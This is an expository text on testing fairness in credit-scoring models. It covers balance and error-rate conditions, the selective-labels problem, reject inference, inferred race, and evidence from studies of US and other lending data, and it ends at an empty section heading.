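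Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm first finds the equal error rates that cost the lender least, then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates. Like the method of Pleiss and colleagues, it uses each applicant's group and changes some scores at random. If the lender may move its cutoff, the algorithm can assign no scores within some range, so that any cutoff in that range gives the same decisions, but this restriction makes the conditions harder to meet.

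In the COMPAS data, the algorithm removed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping scores calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using a US household survey with more than 1,800 facts about each person. They predicted who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and compared people with at most a secondary school education to those with more. The lender refused anyone with more than about a 10% risk of missing payments. In this test they equalized only the false rejection rate.

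| | False rejections, more educated | False rejections, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, most accurate scores | 20.5% | 33.9% | 0.517 |
| All data, equal false rejection rates | 27.3% | 27.3% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out | 39.7% | 48.2% | 0.591 |

The lender's loss, a weighted count of its errors, rose by about 3%. Equalizing the false rejection rates gave the same loss whether or not the scores also had to be calibrated. But some of the improvement for less educated people came with a higher rate of wrongful refusals for more educated people. Leaving out sensitive data such as demographic details, a common way of trying to avoid discrimination, was worse for both groups and for the lender.

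This gets harder with more groups, because the same error rates have to be achievable in all of them. Benger and Ligett give a similar warning about their method for equalizing default rates among approved and refused applicants.

### A separate cutoff for each group

The lender can also leave every score alone and set a different cutoff for each group. This changes who gets a loan but not the average scores, so a model that failed a test of balance will still fail it. Interest rates based on the scores will not change either.

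Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper. They compared people in lower-income neighborhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's, with people elsewhere. Using a national sample of credit files from 2000 to 2021, they predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, leaving out anyone already that far behind.

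They trained logistic regression models and more complex XGBoost models on eight quarters of data at a time and tested them on later quarters. Both kinds of model predicted default less accurately in lower-income areas, although neither used people's location.

Meursault and colleagues then considered a hypothetical lender that approves everyone whose estimated risk is below a single cutoff, chosen to maximize profit on the assumption that one default cancels the gain from four repaid loans. With XGBoost and the most recent training data, this lender approved 85% of the people in lower-income areas who would repay, compared with 91% of those elsewhere. The researchers relaxed the cutoff for lower-income areas until the two shares were about equal. They kept the original cutoff for everyone else, so no one outside those areas lost a loan.

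On later data, they estimated that closing the gap would reduce simulated profit by about 0.6%. The share of everyone in lower-income areas who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. That is more than five extra good loans for each extra default, which should have increased profit, not reduced it, if one default loses as much as four good loans earn. The 0.6% estimate is therefore only a rough guide.

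The extra defaults also hurt borrowers. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, an online summary of the research, points out that a default can lead to aggressive debt collection or a court case.

Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders introduce separate cutoffs when they adopt a better model. On a scale where the highest simulated profit is 1,000, logistic regression with a single cutoff earned just under 990 and left a gap of 7 percentage points between groups in the share of repayers approved. XGBoost with separate cutoffs earned just under 995 and left no gap. A lender could therefore increase its profit by making both changes, although adopting only the better model would increase it slightly more.

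The simulation assumes that people would treat a new loan as they treated their existing debts, and it does not measure profit in dollars. It is also unclear whether US law would allow a lender to use such cutoffs in an ordinary loan program.

### Profit and fairness in credit data

Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight fairness methods on seven credit data sets, with applicants under 25 as one group and older applicants as the other. They measured the average change in profit and in the error-rate gap relative to a model with no fairness adjustment.

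| Method | What it does | Profit | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Resamples the training data so that repayment is unrelated to group | −23% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters applicants' data so that they reveal less about group | −11% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalizes predictions that reveal group | −4% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model against another that tries to guess group | −14% | −3% |
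| Meta fair algorithm | Limits how far the groups' results can differ during training | −7% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | Decides uncertain cases in favor of the disadvantaged group | −31% | −75% |
| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts decisions to equalize error rates | −60% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | Calibrates the scores separately in each group | −27% | +108% |

Calibrating each group separately more than doubled the gap in error rates. Hardt and colleagues designed the equalized odds processor to make those rates equal, but it also widened the gap on average when Kozodoi and colleagues applied it to new applicants.

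Across the best combinations of profit and fairness in each data set, they found that a lender could bring the gap below 0.2 by giving up an average of 4.9% of its profit. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply, but a gap of 0.2 is still wide. It could mean that a lender approves 90% of older repayers and 70% of younger ones, with a similar difference among defaulters.

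The study's measure of the gap can also hide differences. It averages two differences between the groups' approval rates, one among repayers and one among defaulters, and then drops the sign of the result. If a lender approved 10 percentage points fewer young repayers than older ones but 10 points more young defaulters, the measure would be zero. The measure is also close to a comparison of overall approval rates, which helps explain why the two had a correlation of 0.95 in the study.

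Kozodoi and colleagues list the method of Pleiss and colleagues but did not test it or compare average scores. Their results therefore show the cost of making decisions more equal, but not of achieving balance.

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) found that models designed for fairness balanced accuracy and fairness better than standard ones. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that equal approval rates generally cost a lender more than equal approval rates among repayers. However, every model in that study lost money under its main assumptions of 10% interest and a 70% loss on each default. A model that ignored group membership lost $154,000, compared with $180,000 for the standard model, and had smaller gaps between groups.

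Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, combined pairs of the methods that Kozodoi and colleagues had tested one at a time. On a German data set of 1,000 loans, the best combinations reduced the error-rate gap by about a third while lowering accuracy by less than 2%, but some pairs were much less accurate than either method alone. When only age defined the groups, the most accurate pair was right 70% of the time. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data repaid, a lender that approved everyone would be just as accurate and would have the same error rates in every group.

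## Testing balance when refused applicants have no repayment record

The examples so far have stated how many refused applicants would have defaulted. A real lender never finds this out, because someone without a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels* because the data contain an outcome, or label, only for the people a decision-maker selected. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) gives it as a leading example of unfairness that begins in the data and not in the algorithm. Comparing the averages for accepted and rejected applicants avoids the problem because it needs no outcomes, but both balance conditions cover everyone who would default or repay, including people the lender refused.

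### Balance among approved loans

In the example of groups A and B, the lender approves only people who score 0.1. Defaulters and repayers in its records therefore both average 0.1 in each group, so the score appears to satisfy both balance conditions exactly. Among all applicants, the two groups' average scores differ by 0.125 for defaulters and 0.1875 for repayers.

The records are even less useful for measuring false rejections. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, note that the gap in false rejection rates among approved applicants is always zero, since the lender rejected none of them. In their simulated loan market, three fairness algorithms given only approved applicants' outcomes left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups, compared with 38 points for an algorithm that did not account for fairness.

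Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied the problem with 7,414 personal loan applications from new customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers estimated each applicant's chances of getting a loan and of defaulting, then used those chances to simulate decisions and outcomes for everyone. They compared applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions with the rest. Testing models only on funded applicants made the gaps between the groups look smaller than testing them on all applicants. These were gaps in overall average scores, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be for balance.

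### What the missing outcomes leave open

Without further information, a lender can calculate only a range for each average. Group A's 75 known defaulters score 0.1, and its 250 refused applicants score 0.5. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the defaulters' average is 0.1. If all of them would have defaulted, it is (75 × 0.1 + 250 × 0.5)/325 = 0.41.

| | Group A | Group B | Possible gap, B minus A |
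|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters' average | 0.10 to 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.49 | −0.31 to +0.39 |
| Repayers' average | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.41 | −0.11 to +0.31 |

The lender can tell from its records that at least one balance condition fails, but not which group's defaulters have the higher average score, or which group's repayers do. It approved three times as many defaulters in group A as in group B (75 and 25) and three times as many repayers (675 and 225). Because there are only two scores, if both conditions held, the lender would have approved the same share of defaulters in each group, and the same share of repayers. Group A would then have three times as many of each as group B, but the groups are the same size.

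The extremes are also implausible. Group B's defaulters have the higher average score unless its refused applicants would default at less than a ninth of the rate of group A's. If half of group A's refused applicants would default, for example, the gap would reverse only if fewer than 5.6% of group B's would. Most people who know anything about the two groups would probably rule that out.

The range of possible results is especially wide when a lender refuses most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on risk estimates under selective labels, reports 390,644 applications but only 53,367 loans in the 2012 files of the US online lender LendingClub. LendingClub made no loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, who submitted 46% of the applications.

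### Which loan would the applicant have defaulted on?

Whether someone would have defaulted depends on the loan. The same person might repay $3,000 at 10% interest but default on $15,000 at 25%. An auditor therefore has to decide which loan a refused applicant would have received. The auditor could use the amount requested and the rate the lender would have charged, but lenders sometimes approve less than people ask for. In LendingClub's files, the amount listed for an issued loan can reflect such a reduction, while a rejected application lists the full request.

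The choice can change the result of the test. Suppose half of group A's refused applicants would default on the full amount, but only a fifth would default on a loan half that size. With the full amount, the group has 125 defaulters who score 0.5, and the average score of all its defaulters is 0.35. With the smaller loan, it has 50 and the average is 0.26, although nobody's score has changed. The period also matters, since fewer people default within five months than within two years.

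Valdrighi and colleagues allow for two views of a refused applicant's outcome. Either the outcome exists but the lender cannot see it, or an outcome exists only if a loan is made. On the second view, balance across all applicants has no meaning until the auditor specifies a loan.

### Corrections based on past borrowers

Lenders usually use past borrowers' records both to test a model and to correct it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show how this correction can repeat old discrimination. Suppose a lender used to approve only the safest applicants in one group but approved riskier applicants in the other. The first group's past repayers will have lower risk scores than all the applicants in that group who would repay. A cutoff that refuses 10% of those past repayers will refuse more than 10% of the group's current applicants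 who would repay, so the group again faces a stricter standard.

Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants in two groups of equal size that differed in their numbers of bank accounts and missed payments. They chose cutoffs that gave past borrowers in both groups the same false rejection rate. For any target rate between 5% and 42%, applying these cutoffs to all applicants produced a higher false rejection rate for the disadvantaged group.

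The group that will lose isn't always obvious. In a data set of credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou hid the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes and found that corrections based on the rest would disadvantage younger people over a range of cutoffs. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the corrections would disadvantage older people. The problem disappears if the lender approved people at random within each group, even at rates that differed between groups, because past borrowers then represent their groups.

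### Reject inference

Lenders have long used *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. One version fits a model of default to approved loans and applies it to everyone else. If *m*(*X*) is the estimated chance of default for someone with application data *X*, Coston and colleagues estimate a group's average score among defaulters as

E[*S* · *m*(*X*) | *G*] / E[*m*(*X*) | *G*],

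so each applicant counts in proportion to their chance of default. Another version uses only approved loans but gives more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. A borrower who had a 20% chance of approval counts five times.

Both versions assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data would default equally often. This fails if a loan officer noticed something in an interview that the data leave out, or if safer applicants tend to turn down the lender's offer because they have a better one elsewhere. Coston and colleagues simulated outcomes in a way that made the assumption true, so their experiment cannot show how much worse the results would be if it were false.

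The second assumption is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. It fails for groups A and B, where nobody with a score of 0.5 got a loan, and for LendingClub applicants with scores below 660. A model can still produce estimates for these applicants, but only by extrapolating from safer borrowers.

Using the lender's own score as *m*(*X*) makes the test circular. The formula then gives 0.35 for group A's defaulters and 0.475 for group B's. These values are correct if the scores are accurate, but the formula would give the same values if they were not. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, has a similar problem. Its scorecard, built from approved applicants, rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk. The study presents this as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine risk, but it has no repayment records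 for any of the rejected applicants.

Some methods allow for the lender having known more than the data show. They need a *shadow variable*, a fact that helps to predict default but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a study he had co-written on 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable. This had almost no influence on acceptance, but Bücker found that it barely helped to predict default either. None of the 13 facts the bank recorded was suitable, nor were any of the six that Bücker checked at LendingClub.

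He argues that this is no accident, because a lender building a scorecard to predict default will use any fact that helps. The German data therefore gave almost no indication of how selective the bank was. In Bücker's range, the odds of acceptance for a person who would repay were anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times as high as for an otherwise identical person who would default.

### Records on other debts

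Refused applicants often have other debts, and credit bureau files show whether they repaid those debts. The Federal Reserve used these records in its study of credit scores, and Meursault and colleagues used them to compare lower-income neighborhoods with other areas.

Some people repay a credit card but default on a car loan, or the reverse. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for this by assuming only that the two outcomes match as often among refused applicants as among approved applicants with the same recorded data.

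Suppose half of the refused applicants in groups A and B default on other debts, and that defaulting on other debts matches defaulting on this loan for 90% of people. Between 40% and 60% of refused applicants would then have defaulted on this loan. The gap in average score must lie between 0.10 and 0.15 for the groups' defaulters and between 0.16 and 0.22 for their repayers, so the direction of both gaps is known. But the lender would have to estimate the 90% figure from people who score 0.1, since it approved nobody who scores 0.5. The match could well be weaker among refused applicants, for example if some turned to expensive lenders and defaulted because of the higher interest. People with no other debts would also have no repayment record to use.

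### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can also find out how refused applicants would repay by lending to a random sample of them. For example, it could approve one in ten of the applicants who score 0.5 (25 people in group A and 75 in group B) and count each of them ten times when it calculates the average scores. It then doesn't have to assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones.

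If the lender gains 30 on a repaid loan and loses 70 on a default, it would lose about 2,000 on these 100 loans, a tenth of the 20,000 it expects to earn from its other loans. About 50 of the borrowers would default and suffer the consequences. Group A's sample is so small that its observed default rate could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 70%.

Valdrighi and colleagues designed a lending algorithm that approves some riskier applicants to learn more about them. In their simulation it cut the gap in false rejection rates to 3 percentage points. The lender started with 1,000 units of money and held an average of 1,246 over the simulation, compared with more than 1,620 under the algorithms that left large gaps.

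A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness may already have similar evidence. If it assigns applications to officers at random, the most lenient officer will approve some people whom the others would refuse, and the lender can see whether they repay. Rambachan and colleagues use these differences in strictness to narrow the range of possible results.

### Bounds under weaker assumptions

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these methods to give an exact answer can assume a limit on how much refused applicants differ from approved ones. With Rambachan and colleagues' method, the auditor might assume that refused applicants default at between one and two times the rate of approved applicants with the same recorded data. The auditor can then calculate the highest and lowest possible average scores for defaulters and for repayers, the two averages used to test balance.

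They applied their approach to 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank, which funded about a third of them. They built a cautious risk score that assumed refused applicants could be up to twice as risky, and it ranked people differently from a score based only on funded loans. If the bank lent to the safest third, switching between the two scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. To compare groups, they suggest reporting how far refused applicants would have to differ from approved ones before a gap disappears. The one-ninth figure for groups A and B is a simple version of this measure.

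Even a modest link between acceptance and repayment that the recorded data don't explain can leave few firm conclusions. Bücker looked at nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among the German bank's approved existing customers. When he allowed people who would repay to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as people with the same recorded data who would default, only one coefficient, for the worst credit bureau class, still had a clear direction at the 95% confidence level.

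Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that an auditor can sometimes find an alternative decision rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. However, they measure fairness by the gap in approval rates, which a lender can observe in full, whereas average scores among defaulters and repayers depend on the missing outcomes.

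### When race and sex are inferred

Auditors may also not know which group each applicant belongs to. Coots and colleagues explain that US law generally prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' race or sex. The platform they audited therefore inferred sex from first names and race from surnames and addresses. For race, it used *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person is white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of another race.

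An auditor can assign each person to their most likely group, but some assignments will be wrong. Suppose a random fifth of the repayers in each of groups A and B are assigned to the other group. The measured average scores become 0.192 and 0.303, and the gap shrinks from 0.1875 to 0.111 because each assigned group now includes members of the other.

Errors correlated with scores can instead make the gap look larger. If the only mislabelled people are 150 repayers from group B who score 0.1, the gap grows to 0.281. Something like this could happen if Black applicants in mostly white neighborhoods tend to have low risk scores and BISG labels many of them white.

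The alternative is to use the probabilities as weights, so that a person with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the average for Black applicants. This can also hide a gap. For example, 100 people might each have a 50% chance of belonging to group B, based on their surnames and addresses. If the 50 who do belong have an average score of 0.4 and the other 50 have an average of 0.2, weighting gives both groups an average of 0.3.

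Tests of balance need the probability of group membership among defaulters or repayers, but BISG estimates it among people in general. If 50 of 100 people belong to group B, and 40% of group B and 20% of the others default, two thirds of the 30 defaulters belong to group B, but BISG still gives each of them a probability of 50%.

Coots and colleagues mainly used probability weights and got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the most likely labels. But both versions start from the same probabilities, so any errors in those probabilities would affect both.

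Some auditors know the true group of only part of the population. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measures how often missing group labels change which fairness method an audit recommends. Hiding half of the labels at random changed the recommendation in 29.5% of cases, and hiding half in a non-random pattern changed it in 36.5%. Changing only the random seed, with every label present, changed it in 53.8%.

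## What credit data show

Few lending studies report the average scores of defaulters and repayers separately for each group. Most report calibration, error rates or overall average scores, which are only indirect evidence about balance. Many use commercial credit scores, on which a higher number means a safer borrower, so a lower group average means higher predicted risk.

### Scores and later repayment

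In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects minorities and other groups protected by lending law. Credit records do not include race, so the Federal Reserve Board matched a national sample of 301,536 records to Social Security data. The sample showed each person's credit scores in June 2003 and what happened to their debts over the next 18 months.

The Board converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100, with 50 in the middle. On the TransRisk Score, from the credit bureau TransUnion, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. These averages cover everyone in each group, so they do not test balance.

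The Federal Reserve Board also checked whether people with the same score repaid equally often. It counted an outcome as bad if any of a person's accounts fell at least 90 days behind, or if a debt collector or a public record such as a bankruptcy appeared in the file. Scores understated Black people's risk on this measure, predicting bad outcomes for 60.3% when 65.9% had one. On newly opened accounts, the predicted rate was 18.3% and the actual rate was 21.7%. Accounting for age, marital status and neighborhood reduced the first difference only from 5.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and differences in loan type and interest rate explained almost none of the difference on new accounts.

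Recent immigrants, by contrast, defaulted on new accounts over 25% less often than their scores predicted. The Board's explanation was that their short credit histories resemble those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably.

These findings concern average scores and calibration. The Board also drew separate score curves for good and bad accounts in each group. The curves contain the information needed to test balance, but the Board did not discuss the average score for either class.

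In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) found similar miscalibration in a much larger data set, which links credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They used VantageScore 4.0, a score that the three big US credit bureaus developed together. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people.

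VantageScore had found no such bias in its own 2022 study, but it had inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the use of ZIP codes. Inferring race from location can hide much of the difference between groups. In the Federal Reserve's data, the gap between the average scores of white and Black people fell from 28.4 points to 15.1 when the Board inferred race from the makeup of each person's census block.

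### Average scores of people with the same outcome

Bakker and colleagues also tested balance directly, using the 2016 scores of people born between 1978 and 1985. The positive class here consists of those who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt between 2016 and 2020, and the negative class is the rest.

| | Everyone | Did not fall behind | Fell behind | Share who fell behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
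| White | 681 | 735 | 591 | 38% |
| Black | 578 | 660 | 552 | 76% |
| Hispanic | 635 | 699 | 582 | 55% |
| Asian | 721 | 752 | 617 | 23% |

The shares in the last column follow from the three averages in each row.

The score fails both tests of balance. Black people scored 75 points lower on average than white people among those who kept up with their debts, and 39 points lower among those who fell behind. People whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes also scored lower than those whose parents were in the top fifth, by 41 points among those who kept up and 30 among those who fell behind.

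Different rates of falling behind account for only part of the 103-point gap between all white and all Black people. The gap would be about 62 points if both groups had the white mix of outcomes, and about 48 points if both had the Black mix.

Calibration and balance indicate bias in opposite directions. At a given score, Black borrowers are more likely to fall behind on payments than white borrowers, so the score understates their risk as a group. But among borrowers who keep up with payments, Black borrowers have worse scores on average than white borrowers.

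The second gap can cost reliable borrowers money. VantageScore's "prime" band starts at 661, just above the average for Black people who kept up and well below the average for white people who did. In 2024, the average interest rate on new-car loans was 6.87% in that band and 9.83% in the band below. On a $20,000 loan over five years, the higher rate adds about $1,700 in interest.

The outcome in this study is broader than default on a loan. Young adults most often fell behind on phone, television and utility bills that had gone to debt collectors. Low scores may also have caused some of the missed payments by raising interest rates. Because points are not probabilities, the 75-point gap is not necessarily a larger difference in predicted risk than the 39-point gap.

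A stricter comparison includes only people with no late payments in their past or future records. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an account of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that Black 25-year-olds in this group scored over 30 points lower than white 25-year-olds, and Hispanic 25-year-olds scored 13 points lower. The Black–white gap shrinks by more than half by middle age. These gaps show that inputs other than past payments, such as the age of a person's accounts or how much of their credit limit they use, also separate the groups. The comparison is not quite a test of balance, because it holds past payments fixed, and they are one of the inputs to the score.

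These average scores are less certain than the gaps between them. Among people who were never late, the 2026 paper gives averages of 551 for white people and 535 for Black people. Those figures are hard to believe because white people who fell behind average 591, and people who were never late should score higher. An earlier version gives 788 and 773 for 35-year-olds, which is more plausible and leaves almost the same gap.

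A better model might reduce such gaps. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares people's ranks under a machine-learning model with their ranks under a standard credit score, holding constant whether they defaulted. In one sample, switching to the model raised repayers from the lowest fifth of incomes by 3.4 percentile points relative to other repayers, and low-income defaulters by 4.7 points relative to other defaulters. These figures are changes in the gaps between income groups, not the gaps themselves. In other regressions in the paper, low-income repayers fell relative to other repayers, so the result depends on how the comparison is made.

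### How miscalibration changes a balance gap

A score that understates the risk of the group with more defaults usually has smaller balance gaps than a calibrated one. In the example of groups A and B, 750 applicants in group B score 0.5, and half of them would default. If the model gave these people a lower score and left everyone else's unchanged, group A's repayers would still average 0.1625 and its defaulters 0.35.

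| Score given to the 750 | Group B repayers' average | Gap, B minus A | Group B defaulters' average | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (calibrated) | 0.35 | 0.1875 | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.2875 | 0.125 | 0.381 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.1625 | 0 | 0.194 | −0.156 |

Giving these applicants a score of 0.4 narrows both gaps. It changes no decisions at a cutoff of 0.3, but it would give them a lower interest rate if the lender priced by score. A score of 0.2 closes the gap among repayers but makes group B's defaulters look much safer than group A's. The lender would also approve all 750 applicants and lose 15,000 on them if it gains 30 on each repaid loan and loses 70 on each default.

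A small balance gap can therefore come either from accurate predictions or from errors that favor the riskier group, and an auditor has to check calibration to tell which. The gaps that Bakker and colleagues measured would thus probably be wider if the score were calibrated by race. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated that including the predictive information in race would widen the overall gap between Black and white people from 100 points to about 130.

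If the model instead overstates the risk of the group with more defaults, both of that group's average scores rise and the gaps between the groups grow. The gaps shrink if the model understates that group's risk or overstates the safer group's risk.

### Pricing errors at an online lender

Both kinds of error that narrow the gaps appear in Coots and colleagues' audit of a US lending platform. The researchers used the platform's records of monthly repayments to calculate the yearly return on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019.

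| Borrowers | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men suggest that the platform charged them too little for their risk. Both groups defaulted more often, and the platform's own target returns for them were among the highest, so it does not appear to have deliberately accepted lower returns from them because they were safer. Coots and colleagues also tested whether the returns were lower because these borrowers were better at shopping around and took only the cheapest offers. They estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they asked for, and the same pattern remained.

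The platform would not release its risk score, so the researchers built their own from the same information, leaving out race and sex. This blind model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it noticeably understated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overstated women's. The platform's own model appeared to make the same errors, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

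Adding race and sex corrected the calibration but hardly improved how well the model ranked borrowers. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. With the corrected model, which US lenders could not legally use, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

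The audit measures profit and calibration, not balance. A platform can earn less on loans to Black borrowers as a group and still charge Black repayers more than white repayers, if the higher rates don't fully cover the group's additional defaults. Coots and colleagues do not report average scores or interest rates separately for repayers and defaulters, so it is unclear whether this happened. The corrected model would probably raise the scores of both Black repayers and Black defaulters, since repayers can't be identified in advance.

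The profit test also covers only people who received loans. If a lender refused some minority applicants at random but priced everyone else's loans fairly, returns would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination.

### Less accurate scores for some groups

A score can be right on average for a group but poor at telling its members apart. *How Costly is Noise?* found that VantageScore 3.0 predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income US mortgage applicants than for others. For the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, the AUC was 9% lower than for the rest, and the share of the variation in defaults that the score explained was 16% lower.

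For a calibrated score, the share of the variation in default that it explains equals the difference between the average scores of defaulters and repayers. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 10%, and a calibrated score explains 20% of the variation in the first and 16.8% in the second, which is 16% less. Repayers would average 0.080 in the first group and 0.083 in the second, while defaulters would average 0.280 and 0.251. When defaults are rare, lower accuracy therefore makes a group's repayers look only slightly riskier but its defaulters noticeably safer.

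Short credit files are one cause of poor accuracy. According to Bakker and colleagues, the study shows that such files put minority borrowers with solid repayment records in the same category as riskier people. If so, more data about individuals could help reliable borrowers without overstating the creditworthiness of the group as a whole.

*How Costly is Noise?* found no evidence of miscalibration by race among mortgage applicants, whereas Bakker and colleagues found a large amount in the whole population. They suggest that mortgage lenders may use additional information or select applicants in ways that offset the score's errors. The AUC and the share of variation explained don't test balance, because each describes how well a score separates defaulters from repayers within one group. Two groups could have the same AUC even if everyone in one group had a higher risk score than everyone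 in the other.

### Error rates at a cutoff

Hardt, Price and Srebro used the Federal Reserve's figures on TransRisk scores to estimate what equal error rates would cost a lender. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 18% chance of default. It earns the most by setting each racial group's cutoff at the score where the chance of default is 18%.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
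|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal false rejection rates | 92.8% |
| Equal false rejection and false approval rates | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The second rule costs the lender much less than the third because the lender can still make full use of the score in groups where it predicts well. The third rule also requires equal false approval rates, so the lender has to sort every group about as badly as the one where the score predicts worst. The case study measures error rates and profit, so it does not show the cost of equal average scores.

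*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* examines false approvals among 1,344,936 LendingClub loans made between 2007 and 2018. Its model labelled 27% of defaulters with incomes below $50,000 safe, compared with 33% of those earning $50,000 to $100,000 and 44% of those earning more. Calibration was nearly identical across the three groups, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the 17-point gap in error rates between the lowest and highest income groups.

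Removing income from the model shrank the gap to 7.5 points, and removing the loan's interest rate as well shrank it to 3.6 points. LendingClub had given high-income defaulters slightly lower rates than low-income defaulters, with medians of 14.5% and 15.3%, and the model predicted less risk for loans with lower rates. Part of the remaining gap came from the size of the loan, which was correlated with income.

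These results suggest that high-income defaulters also had lower average risk scores, but the study does not report those averages. Scores at the bottom of the scale support the same conclusion. In a simpler version of the model, 2.4% of high-income defaulters scored below 0.15, compared with 0.4% of low-income defaulters. The study gives no false rejection rates, so it cannot show whether low-income repayers were also at a disadvantage. It also covers only loans that LendingClub approved.

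The results from the Philadelphia Fed and from Kozodoi and colleagues are likewise error rates and profits, not average scores.

### Gaps that could be due to chance

None of these gaps means much if the sample is too small. Hurlin and colleagues adapted a standard statistical test, the chi-squared test, to fairness in lending. To test false rejections, an auditor counts the approved and refused repayers in each group, then calculates how many there would be if approval were unrelated to group. The test statistic is

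Σ (actual count − expected count)² / expected count,

added up over the four counts. If it is above 3.84, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

In the earlier examples, the lender refused 125 of the 800 repayers in group A, a false rejection rate of 15.6%, and 150 of the 780 in group K, a rate of 19.2%. If both groups had the same rate, we would expect about 139 and 136 refusals. The test statistic is 3.57, so the test does not reject fairness. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the statistic would be 35.7, and the test would reject fairness decisively. A passed test may therefore mean only that the auditor had too few applicants to detect the gap.

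Hurlin and colleagues applied their tests to differences between men and women in approval rates, error rates and calibration. When a credit model used the borrower's sex, the tests detected unfairness. When it did not, most models passed, but some of the more complex ones failed. The result depended heavily on technical settings chosen before training, so one version of a model could pass while another failed. In some cases, setting a single variable to the same value for every applicant made a failing model pass without reducing its overall accuracy.

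Their main data were the German credit file, which covers only 1,000 borrowers. They repeated the exercise on a much larger data set to show that the method works at that scale. Their tests do not compare the average scores of repayers or defaulters.

Small samples are one problem with public credit data. Another is that a method can score well on fairness by giving every applicant the same label. Giang and colleagues compared error rates for men and women in five public data sets. On the German data, an ordinary model was right 73% of the time, with gaps between men and women of 6 percentage points in false rejections and 10 points in false approvals. One fairness method reduced both gaps to zero, but its accuracy was 69.7%, the same as approving everyone. On a data set from a 2009 competition, the method with the best fairness results also gave every applicant the same label.

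The positive class also differs between data sets. It is good credit in the German data and bad credit in the competition data, so a gap in "equal opportunity" concerns repayers in the first and defaulters in the second. The competition data's label is doubtful, because the class sizes that Giang and colleagues list would mean that about three quarters of the borrowers had bad credit. None of the five comparisons reports average scores by class.

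## What lenders and regulators measure

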